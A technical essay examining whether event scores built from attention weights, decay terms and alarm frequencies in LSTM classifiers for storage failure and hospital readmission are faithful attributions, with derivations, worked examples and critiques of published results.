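# Scoring Input Events in LSTM Classifiers from Attention, Decay and Frequency, and Whether the Scores Are Faithful

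## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to an event, and when is the attribution faithful?

Researchers have built neural networks that read a log of past events and predict what will happen next, such as whether a storage device will fail or what will bring a patient back to hospital. Some of these networks also give each past event a score, which the researchers present as a measure of how much that event contributed to the prediction. The scores come from weights inside the network.

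*Explainable Failure Predictions with RNN Classifiers based on Time Series Data* (Giurgiu and Schumann, 2019) describes one such device, which logged 69 alarms over 14 days in June 2018. The device logs an alarm when a measurement crosses a threshold that experts have set, for instance when a write takes longer than 30 milliseconds. The paper's model put the probability that the device would fail within the next three days at 0.87, and the device did fail. An engineer who gets that number will ask which alarms caused the prediction, and the model provides scores as an answer. Two alarms on day 14 for peak back-end write time (the longest that any disk behind the controller took to respond to a write) have a combined score of 0.80. Three slow-write alarms from the same evening have 0.63, and the alarms from the first evening have 0.00.

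The engineer's question is about the model, so answering it may not show what was wrong with the disk. A slow write may be a symptom of a dying drive, and a model can predict well from symptoms. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about genetics, where importance scores give researchers hypotheses about which stretches of a genome matter for some function, but the researchers still have to test those hypotheses in the laboratory. So a score could describe the model perfectly and still mislead someone about the hardware. The more basic worry is that the score may not describe the model accurately.

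### From a log to a prediction

*The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of such models for health records, defines an event by its time, type and value, and a history as a chronological sequence of sets of events. Events within a set are unordered. The storage model drops the value and keeps only that a threshold was crossed. It also groups alarms that are close together in time into windows, so the 69 alarms become 15 windows. In hospital data, a window is usually a visit. Each event type has an embedding, a vector that the network learns during training. The simplest way to represent a window is to add up the embeddings of its events.

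The window vectors then go, one at a time and in order, into a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. This is a recurrent network, which means that at each step it combines the new input with what it has kept from earlier steps. It keeps a cell state $c$, which serves as memory, and a hidden state $h$, which it outputs. With $w_t$ for the vector of window $t$, the update is

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \tanh(U_z w_t + R_z h_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{(candidate)}\\
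i_t &= \sigma(U_i w_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
f_t &= \sigma(U_f w_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(U_o w_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t && \text{(cell state)}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{(hidden state)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps any number to between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training sets the matrices $U$ and $R$ and the vectors $b$. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) gives these equations for the variant without "peepholes", which are extra links from the cell to the gates. The input gate sets how much of the candidate, the new material, enters the cell. The forget gate sets how much of the old content stays, which *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes as whether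 to "flush" it. The output gate controls how much of the cell shows in the hidden state.

If a memory cell holds 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the candidate is 0.6 and the input gate is 0.5, the cell's new content is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.02. With an output gate of 0.7, the hidden state is 0.7 × tanh(1.02), or about 0.54. All three gates depend on the previous hidden state, so how much of an alarm enters the cell depends on the alarms before it. What enters is then multiplied by every later forget gate. In a history of 15 windows, the contribution from the third window is multiplied by twelve of them. If each is 0.9, 28 percent of the contribution remains at the end, compared with almost nothing if each is 0.5. Greff and colleagues compared the standard design with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, in 5,400 training runs, and found that the forget gate was one of the two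 parts that mattered most.

After the last window, the network turns the final hidden state into a probability, $\hat y = \sigma(a \cdot h_T + b)$, where $a$ is a vector of learned output weights.

The LSTM dates from the 1990s. Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *xLSTM* that transformers, which use attention instead of recurrence, have since overtaken it at large scale, but they note that LSTMs are still used for flood warnings and the magnetic control of fusion reactors. Health-record models now include both LSTMs and transformers, according to Zhu and colleagues.

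Attention also appears inside recurrent models, as a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. The network computes a relevance number $s_j$ for each of several vectors $u_1, \dots, u_N$, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into attention weights:

$$
\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_k}}, \qquad u = \sum_j \alpha_j u_j .
$$

Relevance numbers of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. A large weight alone does not show whether its vector pushed the prediction up or down, because that depends on the vector and the rest of the network.

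These weights don't necessarily reflect when events happened. To account for time, a model can add a decay term, a learned function of elapsed time that lies between 0 and 1 and scales each event's input to the network. In *Interpretable Representation Learning for Healthcare via Capturing Disease Progression through Time*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues gave every medical code its own decay term, so that a chronic illness could count for longer than influenza. Giurgiu and Schumann adopted much of that design, and the 0.80 and 0.63 in their example combine attention weights, decay terms and the number of times each alarm went off.

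### What counts as a contribution

An attribution assigns each input a number that is supposed to be its contribution to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it for a function $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a baseline input $x'$ as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. They need the baseline because people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For a picture, the baseline might be a black image. For the storage device, a natural choice is a fortnight without alarms. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines each score as a contribution to the difference $F(x) - F(x')$.

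If the scores add up to exactly that difference, the attribution has the property of completeness:

$$
\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = F(x) - F(x') .
$$

Suppose the storage model gives a probability of 0.03 to a device with no alarms. Complete attributions for the failing device would add up to 0.87 − 0.03 = 0.84. The scores Giurgiu and Schumann list for it add up to more than 2.6, and nothing in their formula ties the total to the output. The scores might still rank the alarms correctly, but the engineer can't read 0.80 as "these two alarms raised the probability of failure by 0.80".

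A more direct way to measure an event's importance is leave-one-out, which deletes the event, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. This is easy to understand, but the scores are misleading when events duplicate each other. If either of two alarms is enough to trigger the prediction, deleting only one changes nothing, so both score zero, even though deleting both would reverse the prediction.

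Gradient importance uses the slope of the output with respect to an input. Madsen and colleagues explain that an input matters if a small change in it causes a big change in the output. An alarm either occurs or doesn't, so in practice one takes the slope with respect to the number that encodes its presence. The slope only describes how the output changes near the current input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives $x$ no importance, even though $x$ alone raised the output from its baseline. Similarly, when a failure model is already nearly certain, each further alarm could have a slope close to zero.

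Requiring completeness doesn't single out one attribution either. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero for both inputs and actual values $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. The output is 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. It gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller input all the way along the line. The Shapley-Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders. It gives each input one half. Both attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them "somewhat subjective". An engineer who asks for an alarm's contribution therefore also needs to specify what it is compared with and which other alarms are present.

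### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, two qualities that people often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. A system can have a high degree of one and none of the other.

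To show this, they imagine a program that answers questions about a text and highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and so make better decisions. The program would therefore do well in a study that measured only users' performance, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how it got its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

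The same confusion can arise with storage alarms. Before building their own model, Giurgiu and Schumann tried LIME on a classifier that read the raw measurements. LIME explains one prediction by altering the input many times and fitting a simple model to the results. It gave the highest scores to jumps in read time on the first day, 12 days before the failure, and they counted this against it because recent spikes matter more in a real storage system. That argument is about plausibility. If the classifier had in fact relied on the first day, LIME's explanation was accurate and gave the engineers a reason to distrust the classifier. A stronger complaint was that the quality of the explanation depended heavily on how many slices they cut the series into, and finding a good number took a lot of trial and error. If an explanation changes with a setting that isn't part of the model, there is good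 reason to doubt that it is faithful.

The high scores for late alarms in Giurgiu and Schumann's own model are plausible in this way, but that is not evidence that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg even argue that human judgment should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could already tell how the model worked would not need the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think it unhelpful to ask for a yes or no answer on whether an explanation is faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. This seems right for event scores, since an engineer mostly needs to know whether the top few alarms can be relied on for devices like the one at hand. But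 Jacovi and Goldberg note that a list with one score per event assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, and there is little reason to expect this of an LSTM, whose gates depend on earlier events.

### Built-in explanations and the parts they leave out

A post-hoc explanation comes from applying a separate procedure, such as LIME or gradients, to a finished model. A built-in explanation, which Madsen and colleagues call "intrinsic", comes from the structure of the model itself, as when one follows the branches of a decision tree. Event scores use attention weights and decay terms that are part of the model, and changing one of them changes the vector that goes into the LSTM. Giurgiu and Schumann reasonably call their approach "ante-hoc" for this reason, although one reads the scores after training, for one prediction at a time, as with a post-hoc explanation.

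Building attention into a model doesn't establish that its scores are faithful. A decision tree is readable throughout, but only part of a model with attention is. Madsen and colleagues point out that the recurrent layer remains a black box that can mix information from different inputs or move it from one position to another. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking by the same tests as any post-hoc method. Bai and colleagues criticize earlier models for putting the decay inside the recurrent units, which people usually treat as black boxes. They make the fairly careful claim that their own decay controls how information about each disease flows into the model, but that information still passes through recurrent units afterwards.

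### Where the recurrence sits

What a score can show depends on where the recurrent network sits in relation to the weighted sum.

In the storage model and in Bai and colleagues' hospital model, the recurrence comes after the sum. If $e_n$ is the embedding of event type $n$ and $s_{t,n}$ is its score in window $t$, then

$$
w_t = \sum_n s_{t,n}\, e_n, \qquad \hat y = \sigma\big(a \cdot \mathrm{LSTM}(w_1, \dots, w_T) + b\big),
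$$

where $\mathrm{LSTM}(\dots)$ stands for the last hidden state. (The hospital model chooses among 18 groups of diagnoses, so its last step is a softmax.) Each score belongs to a definite event type in a definite window, which is what the engineer wants. But the score stops at the LSTM's input. If a forget gate wipes out everything the LSTM stored from window 11, the scores in window 11 stay exactly as they were.

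Text classifiers usually have the order reversed. In the models that Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined, the LSTM reads the embeddings first, and attention then forms a weighted sum of its hidden states:

$$
h_1, \dots, h_T = \mathrm{LSTM}(e_1, \dots, e_T), \qquad \hat y = \sigma\Big(a \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big).
$$

Here the attention weights are applied just before the output, so $\alpha_t\,(a \cdot h_t)$ is an exact share of the sum that decides the prediction. But the LSTM reads the text in both directions, so the hidden state at one word can carry information from any other word, and a weight on position $t$ is not necessarily a weight on the word there. The dispute over whether attention explains anything is mainly about models of this type.

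Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, took the recurrence out of the path from event to output altogether. Their model, which they tested on predicting heart failure, uses recurrent networks only to compute the weights. For a yes-or-no prediction it amounts to

$$
\hat y = \sigma\Big(a \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t\, \beta_t \odot v_t + b\Big),
$$

where $v_t$ is the plain sum of the embeddings in visit $t$, $\alpha_t$ is a weight for the whole visit, and $\beta_t$ is a vector of weights for the separate entries of $v_t$. Choi and colleagues describe this as the standard attention design inverted. Since only sums and products lie between an embedding and the final $\sigma$, they can follow each diagnosis all the way to the output and state its share. They do so while holding $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, however, and both come from recurrent networks that read the same diagnoses. Delete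 one diagnosis from the record, and the weights on the other visits can change too.

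## How are attention, decay and frequency combined into one score per event?

The scoring formula in the storage model comes from Timeline, a hospital model that Bai and colleagues published in 2018. Timeline predicts the main diagnosis at a patient's next hospital admission from their insurance claims. Each visit in the claims has diagnosis and procedure codes, about eight for an average hospital stay. Giurgiu and Schumann had to extend the formula because storage alarms repeat and aren't grouped into visits, but its core is easiest to derive for a hospital visit.

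Timeline gives each code a weight that depends on the other codes in the visit and on how long ago the visit took place. A plain sum of embeddings would count insomnia as much as high blood pressure, although high blood pressure is a far better sign of hypertensive heart disease.

### Attention within a visit

The same code can mean different things in different visits. Sepsis, for example, can come from bacteria or viruses, and its effects range from kidney injury to nervous system damage. Timeline therefore first computes a context vector for each code by mixing its embedding with those of the other codes in the visit. Convolutional and recurrent networks can also build context vectors, but they are designed for ordered inputs, and the codes in a visit have no order. Bai and colleagues instead used the attention formula from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues,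 2017), which introduced the transformer.

Two learned matrices turn each embedding $e_n$ into a query $q_n$ and a key $k_n$. The match between the query of one code and the key of another sets how much attention the one pays to the other:

$$
q_n = W_Q e_n, \qquad k_n = W_K e_n, \qquad
\alpha_{nx} = \frac{\exp(q_n \cdot k_x / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_y \exp(q_n \cdot k_y / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad
g_n = \sum_x \alpha_{nx}\, e_x .
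$$

Here $n$ is the attending event, $x$ is the event it attends to, $d$ is the length of the queries and keys, and $g_n$ is the context vector of $n$. Each event also attends to itself. The weights of each attending event form a row that adds up to 1. The columns have no fixed sum, because the attention from sepsis to kidney injury can differ from the attention from kidney injury to sepsis.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the softmax weights from becoming too extreme. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. Timeline uses $d = 100$, so a typical dot product would have a size of around 10. Relevance numbers of 10 and 0 give weights of 0.99995 and 0.00005. Dividing them by $\sqrt{100}$ turns them into 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products leave the softmax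 with extremely small gradients, which would make training hard.

Timeline's attention is simpler than a transformer's in two ways that help keep the score easy to interpret. Timeline sums the embeddings themselves, whereas a transformer first multiplies each attended vector by a third matrix. Timeline also uses only one attention calculation, called a head, so each embedding gets one coefficient. The original transformer ran eight heads in parallel, which would give each event eight coefficients, each applied to a different transformation of its embedding, with no obvious way to merge them into one number.

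### The decay term

Attention within a visit takes no account of when the visit happened. For that, Timeline multiplies each context vector by a decay term,

$$
\delta(n, \Delta) = \sigma(\theta_n - \mu_n \Delta),
$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of days from the visit to the date of the prediction. The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, the same one that the LSTM uses for its gates. The decay term works much like a gate placed in front of the network, except that its setting depends only on the event type and the elapsed time. The learned number $\theta_n$ sets the influence of the code at $\Delta = 0$, and $\mu_n$ sets how fast that influence changes.

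Bai and colleagues started training with $\theta = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$ for every code. This gives a decay term of 0.73 on the day of the visit, 0.50 after 10 days, 0.12 after 30 days and less than 0.01 after 60. When $\theta$ and $\mu$ are both positive, the term passes one half at $\Delta = \theta/\mu$. A larger $\theta$ produces a plateau followed by a drop. With $\theta = 5$ and the same $\mu$, the term starts at 0.99, is still 0.88 after 30 days and reaches one half at 50 days. An exponential decay can't produce this plateau because it falls by the same fraction each day.

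After training, the curve for acute epiglottitis was close to zero at 10 days and the curve for influenza at 20 days. The curves for alcoholic cirrhosis and breast cancer took about 100 days to get that low. The curve for ordinary high blood pressure started fairly low and fell quickly. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the condition being so common among these patients that it does little to predict an admission.

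For congestive heart failure, the decay term grows with time instead of shrinking, because the formula allows a negative $\mu$ and training produced one for this code. With $\theta = 1$ and $\mu = -0.1$, for instance, the term would rise from 0.73 on the day of the visit to 0.95 after 20 days. An old diagnosis therefore passes more into the network than a fresh one, so "decay term" is a misnomer here. Bai and colleagues interpret the curve as a sign that heart failure is a serious chronic disease whose influence is high "irrespective of time". That fits most of the curve, which very quickly gets close to its upper limit of 1 and stays there. It doesn't explain the rise at the start, since a constant high influence would need only a large $\theta$ and a $\mu$ of zero.

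### Why the decay is a sigmoid

Bai and colleagues wanted older visits to contribute less to the LSTM's input, so they weighted the codes with separate sigmoids, which allow all the weights in a visit to shrink together. With softmax, the more usual choice, the weights within a visit always add up to 1, so a visit from last year would contribute as much as one from yesterday. If a visit had only one code, that code would get a weight of 1 however old it was.

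Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Aware Attention for Enhanced Electronic Health Records Modeling*, made a different choice for a transformer that reads health records. They also use a sigmoid of elapsed time, with one curve for all codes, but they multiply the relevance number by it before applying the softmax:

$$
\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\; \omega(\Delta)\right), \qquad
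\omega(\Delta) = \sigma(a_0 + a_1\Delta + \dots + a_s\Delta^s).
$$

The weights still add up to 1. When $\omega$ goes to zero, the relevance number goes to zero too, and since $e^0 = 1$, the old event keeps some weight. If its relevance number was negative, the decay increases its weight. Two events with relevance numbers of 3 and −3, for example, have weights of 0.998 and 0.002. If the second event is so old that its relevance number shrinks to 0, its weight rises to 0.05. A low $\omega$ therefore doesn't mean that the event has little weight, whereas a low $\delta$ in Timeline does limit how much of a context vector gets through. Yu and colleagues still report that their model beat earlier models on two hospital datasets.

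Timeline's arrangement, a softmax followed by a sigmoid, has since proved useful in large language models. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 variants and found that a sigmoid gate on the output of the attention step consistently improved performance. The gate also reduced the share of attention going to the first token of the text, averaged over layers, from 46.7 percent in the baseline model to 4.8 percent. Earlier work had attributed this concentration on the first token, known as an attention sink, to softmax weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the model has to put surplus attention on some token. The gate in Qiu and colleagues' models depends on the content of the text, while Timeline's decay term depends only on the code and its age. Timeline can therefore shut out an old visit but has no comparable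 way to shut out a recent, irrelevant one.

### From context vectors to one score per code

Timeline's window vector is the sum of the context vectors, each multiplied by its decay term. A context vector is itself a sum of embeddings, so one can substitute it and swap the order of the two sums:

$$
\begin{aligned}
w &= \sum_n \delta(n,\Delta)\, g_n
   = \sum_n \delta(n,\Delta) \sum_x \alpha_{nx}\, e_x \\
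  &= \sum_x \Big( \sum_n \delta(n,\Delta)\, \alpha_{nx} \Big) e_x
   = \sum_x \varphi(x)\, e_x ,
\end{aligned}
\qquad
\varphi(x) = \sum_n \delta(n,\Delta)\, \alpha_{nx}.
$$

The coefficient $\varphi(x)$ is the composite score of code $x$. To compute it, each code's attention weight on $x$ is multiplied by the attending code's decay term, and the products are summed over all codes in the visit. The regrouping is exact, so the window vector is the same whether it is written as a sum of context vectors or as a sum of embeddings weighted by these coefficients.

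Bai and colleagues write that if $\varphi(x)$ is large, information about the code flows into the network and contributes to the final prediction. The claim about information flow is roughly right, but the size of the embedding also matters, since a score of 1 on a short vector can change $w$ less than a score of 0.5 on a long one. Whether the information contributes to the prediction depends on what the LSTM does with the window vector. Timeline's LSTM is bidirectional (it reads the visits both forwards and backwards), and it predicted slightly more accurately with these window vectors than with plain sums. *ConCare* (2019), a paper on a later hospital model, says that Timeline's recurrent network forgets old visits quickly, which disrupts the effect of the learned decay.

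### From hospital visits to storage alarms

Storage devices produce a stream of timestamped alarms without natural windows like hospital visits, so Giurgiu and Schumann grouped the alarms by time using Song and Wang's algorithm from *Ckmeans.1d.dp* (2011). The algorithm solves the k-means problem, which is to divide $n$ numbers into $k$ groups that minimize the sum of squared distances from each number to its group's mean. The standard method starts with guessed group centers and improves them step by step, and it can produce different groups on different runs. Song and Wang's algorithm finds the best solution directly for numbers on a line.

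They sort the numbers and build the answer up from smaller problems. Suppose the last group begins at the $j$-th number. Then the numbers before it must themselves be in the best possible $m-1$ groups, or one could improve the whole solution by regrouping them. If $D[i,m]$ is the smallest total for the first $i$ numbers in $m$ groups, and $d(x_j, \dots, x_i)$ is the sum of squared distances within one group, then

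$$
D[i,m] = \min_{m \le j \le i} \big\{ D[j-1,\,m-1] + d(x_j, \dots, x_i) \big\}.
$$

For alarms at hours 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11 and two groups, a split after hour 3 gives a total squared distance from the group means of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The other possible splits give 38.5, 50 and 65, so the windows are {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11}. The number of steps grows with $n^2 k$ for $n$ alarms and $k$ groups, which is small for the failing device's 69 alarms. The same log always produces the same windows.

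The algorithm needs the number of groups as an input. The scores depend on the grouping because alarms attend only to other alarms in their window, so moving an alarm to the next window changes the attention it gives and receives. The number of groups is a little like the number of slices in LIME, which Giurgiu and Schumann found troublesome. But the windows are part of the model, so choosing different ones changes the prediction as well as the explanation.

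Alarms also repeat. Timeline treats a visit as a set in which each code either occurs or doesn't, but a slow-write alarm can go off three times in an evening. Giurgiu and Schumann therefore multiply by the frequency. Writing $r_n$ for the number of times that event type $n$ occurs in the window, their Equation 6 gives the score

$$
\varphi(x) = \sum_n r_n\, \delta(n,\Delta)\, \alpha_{nx}.
$$

They also had to redefine $\Delta$. In the hospital data there is always a next admission to measure to, but a healthy storage device has no failure date. They measure to the end of the three-day prediction window instead, so even an alarm at the moment of prediction has a $\Delta$ of three days. This makes no difference to what the model can learn. If $\Delta'$ is the time from the alarm to the moment of prediction, in days, then

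$$
\theta - \mu(\Delta' + 3) = (\theta - 3\mu) - \mu\Delta',
$$

and training can make up for the extra three days by choosing a different $\theta$. It does mean that $\theta$ no longer describes the influence of a fresh alarm. For that one has to look at $\theta - 3\mu$.

### Attention shares out a fixed total

Equation 6 has two properties that affect how to interpret the scores. The proofs are not from either paper, but they rely only on the equation and the fact that each row of attention weights adds up to 1.

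Adding up the scores of all the events in a window gives

$$
\sum_x \varphi(x) = \sum_x \sum_n r_n\, \delta(n,\Delta)\, \alpha_{nx}
= \sum_n r_n\, \delta(n,\Delta) \underbrace{\sum_x \alpha_{nx}}_{=\,1}
= \sum_n r_n\, \delta(n,\Delta).
$$

The attention weights don't affect a window's total score, which depends only on which events occurred, how often and how long ago. The weights determine how that total is divided among the events in the window. So if the last window of a log has a much higher total than the first, the difference comes entirely from the frequencies and the decay terms. In a window with a single event type, attention doesn't affect the event's score either, because its attention weight must be 1. The score is then the event's frequency times its decay term.

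In Timeline every frequency is 1 and every decay term is below 1, so the scores in a visit can't add up to more than the number of codes. Bai and colleagues published scores for two made-up patients with nine visits between them, and eight of those visits are within this limit. The ninth has three codes, so its scores should total no more than 3, but they total 3.68, with 1.94 for a bone fracture caused by disease, 1.74 for an X-ray of the spine and 0 for high blood pressure. The X-ray's score, 1.739 before rounding, is identical to that of a breast symptom in the other patient's record, so a copying error is one possible explanation.

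### The decay and frequency belong to the attending event

The other property is that the score of $x$ uses the frequency and decay term of $n$, the event attending to $x$. The frequency and decay of $x$ itself enter only through $r_x\, \delta(x,\Delta)\, \alpha_{xx}$, the term in which $x$ attends to itself. An event that occurs often and decays slowly therefore contributes a lot, but most of its contribution may go to the scores of other events.

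This makes it harder to explain a score by the event's own decay curve, as Bai and colleagues do. One of their made-up patients had a visit 153 days before the prediction in which spinal stenosis and chronic heart disease each scored 1.0, which they attribute to the slow decay of those two codes. Slow decay does explain why there was still some score to divide among the visit's codes after five months. But the two codes received it only because codes with large decay terms, perhaps these two themselves, attended to them. The low decay term for high blood pressure also can't by itself explain why that code scored 0 in every visit where it appeared. The other codes in the visit must also have given it almost no attention.

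In the other patient's last visit, much of one code's score comes from another code. The visit has two codes, breast cancer with a score of 1.87 and an office consultation with a score of 0. The cancer score is the sum of two products, one from each code, and neither product can exceed 1. The consultation therefore contributes at least 0.87, nearly half of the cancer score, even though its own score is 0. Deleting the consultation from the record would leave the cancer code alone in the visit and reduce its score to its own decay term, which is below 1.

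### A worked example

This invented example illustrates both properties. A window contains three event types. A and B each occurred once, and C occurred six times but has almost completely decayed.

| Attending event | Frequency | Decay | Attention to A | Attention to B | Attention to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C | 6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

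Frequency times decay is 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C. These are the amounts that the three events have to give away. Each event divides its amount according to its row of attention weights, and the score of an event is what it receives:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\varphi(A) &= 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.54 + 0.10 + 0.48 = 1.12\\
\varphi(B) &= 0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.27 + 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.68\\
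\varphi(C) &= 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.09 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.20
\end{aligned}
$$

The scores add up to 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.00. C has the lowest score by a wide margin, although it occurred six times. Of its 0.6, only 0.06 stayed with C, and 0.48 went to A.

If C had gone off twelve times instead of six, its score would have risen only from 0.20 to 0.26, while A's would have risen from 1.12 to 1.60, even though nothing about A had changed. An engineer who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that A had become more important.

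Deleting C lowers the total score by 0.60, three times C's own score. In the rows for A and B, the attention weight on C moves to A and B in proportion to that row's other weights, so A's row becomes (0.67, 0.33) and B's becomes (0.22, 0.78). The scores are then 0.71 for A and 0.69 for B, which total 1.40, and A's clear lead over B almost disappears.

### The published storage scores seem to follow another rule

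The scores that Giurgiu and Schumann list for the failing device don't look like the output of Equation 6. In window 15, the last one before the prediction, the 0.80 for the two peak write-time alarms is 2 × 0.4, and the 0.63 for the three slow-write alarms is 3 × 0.21. Another alarm that went off three times has 3 × 0.04 = 0.12. In each case the score is the alarm's own frequency times a second number. Equation 6 has no such factor, because the frequencies in it belong to the attending events and stay inside the sum. The rule behind the published scores seems to be

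$$
\varphi'(x) = r_x \sum_n \delta(n,\Delta)\, \alpha_{nx}.
$$

For the example with A, B and C, this gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\varphi'(A) &= 1 \times (0.54 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 0.72\\
\varphi'(B) &= 1 \times (0.27 + 0.35 + 0.01) = 0.63\\
\varphi'(C) &= 6 \times (0.09 + 0.05 + 0.01) = 0.90
\end{aligned}
$$

C moves from last place to first. The total becomes 2.25 and now varies with the attention weights, because attention on a frequent event adds more to it than equal attention on a rare one.

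Equation 6 is correct if the network multiplies each context vector by its event's frequency, and the other rule is correct if the network multiplies each embedding by that frequency before attention mixes the embeddings. An engineer would probably prefer the second design, in which an alarm that keeps going off raises its own score, but the score has to match the network that made the prediction. If that network follows Equation 6, the published numbers are not the coefficients of the embeddings, and if it follows the other rule, the equation is wrong. The program code would show which rule the network follows.

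A third possibility is to feed each occurrence to the attention step as a separate event, so that C appears six times. The six copies have the same key, so together they attract six times as much attention as one copy would, before the softmax scales each row to add up to 1 again. Each copy also has its own context vector. The frequency then matters on both sides, for the attention an event pays and for the attention it receives. Adding up the scores of C's copies gives yet another set of results:

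| Event | Equation 6 | Own frequency times the sum | Each occurrence separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Total | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

Equation 6 and the rule behind the published scores agree when all event types in a window have the same frequency, or when every event attends only to itself. They differ most when one alarm goes off far more often than the rest, which is when an engineer would most want to know whether the repetition mattered.

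For the failing device, the mismatch probably doesn't change the order of the alarms in window 15. If every alarm type in that window went off two or three times, Equation 6 would give the first alarm a score between 0.80 (2 × 0.4) and 1.20 (3 × 0.4). The same calculation gives 0.42 to 0.63 for the slow-write alarm and 0.08 to 0.12 for the third. These ranges don't overlap, so the order would be the same under either rule, although the first alarm's score could be 50% higher than the one Giurgiu and Schumann published.

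## Do these scores show what moved the LSTM's output?

A composite score is the coefficient of an event's embedding in the window vector. It does not measure how the LSTM uses that vector, so the claim that the scores explain a prediction needs separate evidence. For the storage model and Timeline, the evidence consists of accuracy figures, a few example histories and one experiment on a made-up patient.

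### The storage results

Giurgiu and Schumann collected performance measurements every five minutes from more than 130 storage environments, over 14 days in May 2018 and 14 in June. They applied the experts' thresholds and got 266,081 alarms of 15 types. They counted a device as failing if it logged an error within the next three days that contained the phrase "the device or drive is likely to fail soon". For every device counted as failing, 32 were not.

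With so few failures, a model that never predicted one would be right 97 percent of the time. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure. It averages the share of failing devices and the share of healthy devices that the model classifies correctly, so a model that never predicts a failure scores 0.50.

| Model | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
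| Plain LSTM | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| LSTM with attention and decay | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

Precision is the share of predicted failures that were real, recall is the share of real failures that the model predicted, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The precision and F1 of the model with attention and decay imply a recall of about 0.20, so it missed roughly four failures in five. About seven in ten of the failures it predicted didn't happen. Giurgiu and Schumann attribute the modest results to the rarity of failures and to not having tuned either LSTM.

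The plain LSTM reads a simple sum of embeddings, with each alarm counted as often as it occurred, and does almost as well as the full model. This supports Giurgiu and Schumann's claim that their model doesn't sacrifice accuracy for explanations. But it also means an LSTM can select the useful alarms without attention or decay in front of it. If the LSTM in the full model still does some of this selection, the scores won't show it.

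Giurgiu and Schumann assessed the explanations by judging whether the scores for three devices made sense. The model gave these devices failure probabilities of 0.87, 0.23 and 0.31, and it was right about all three. None of the examples is a false positive, although false positives make up most of the model's failure predictions and are where an engineer would most want to know what went wrong. The alarm type with the highest score, peak back-end write time, is also one of the rarest. It accounts for 238 of the 266,081 alarms, so the model had little data to learn its embedding and decay term.

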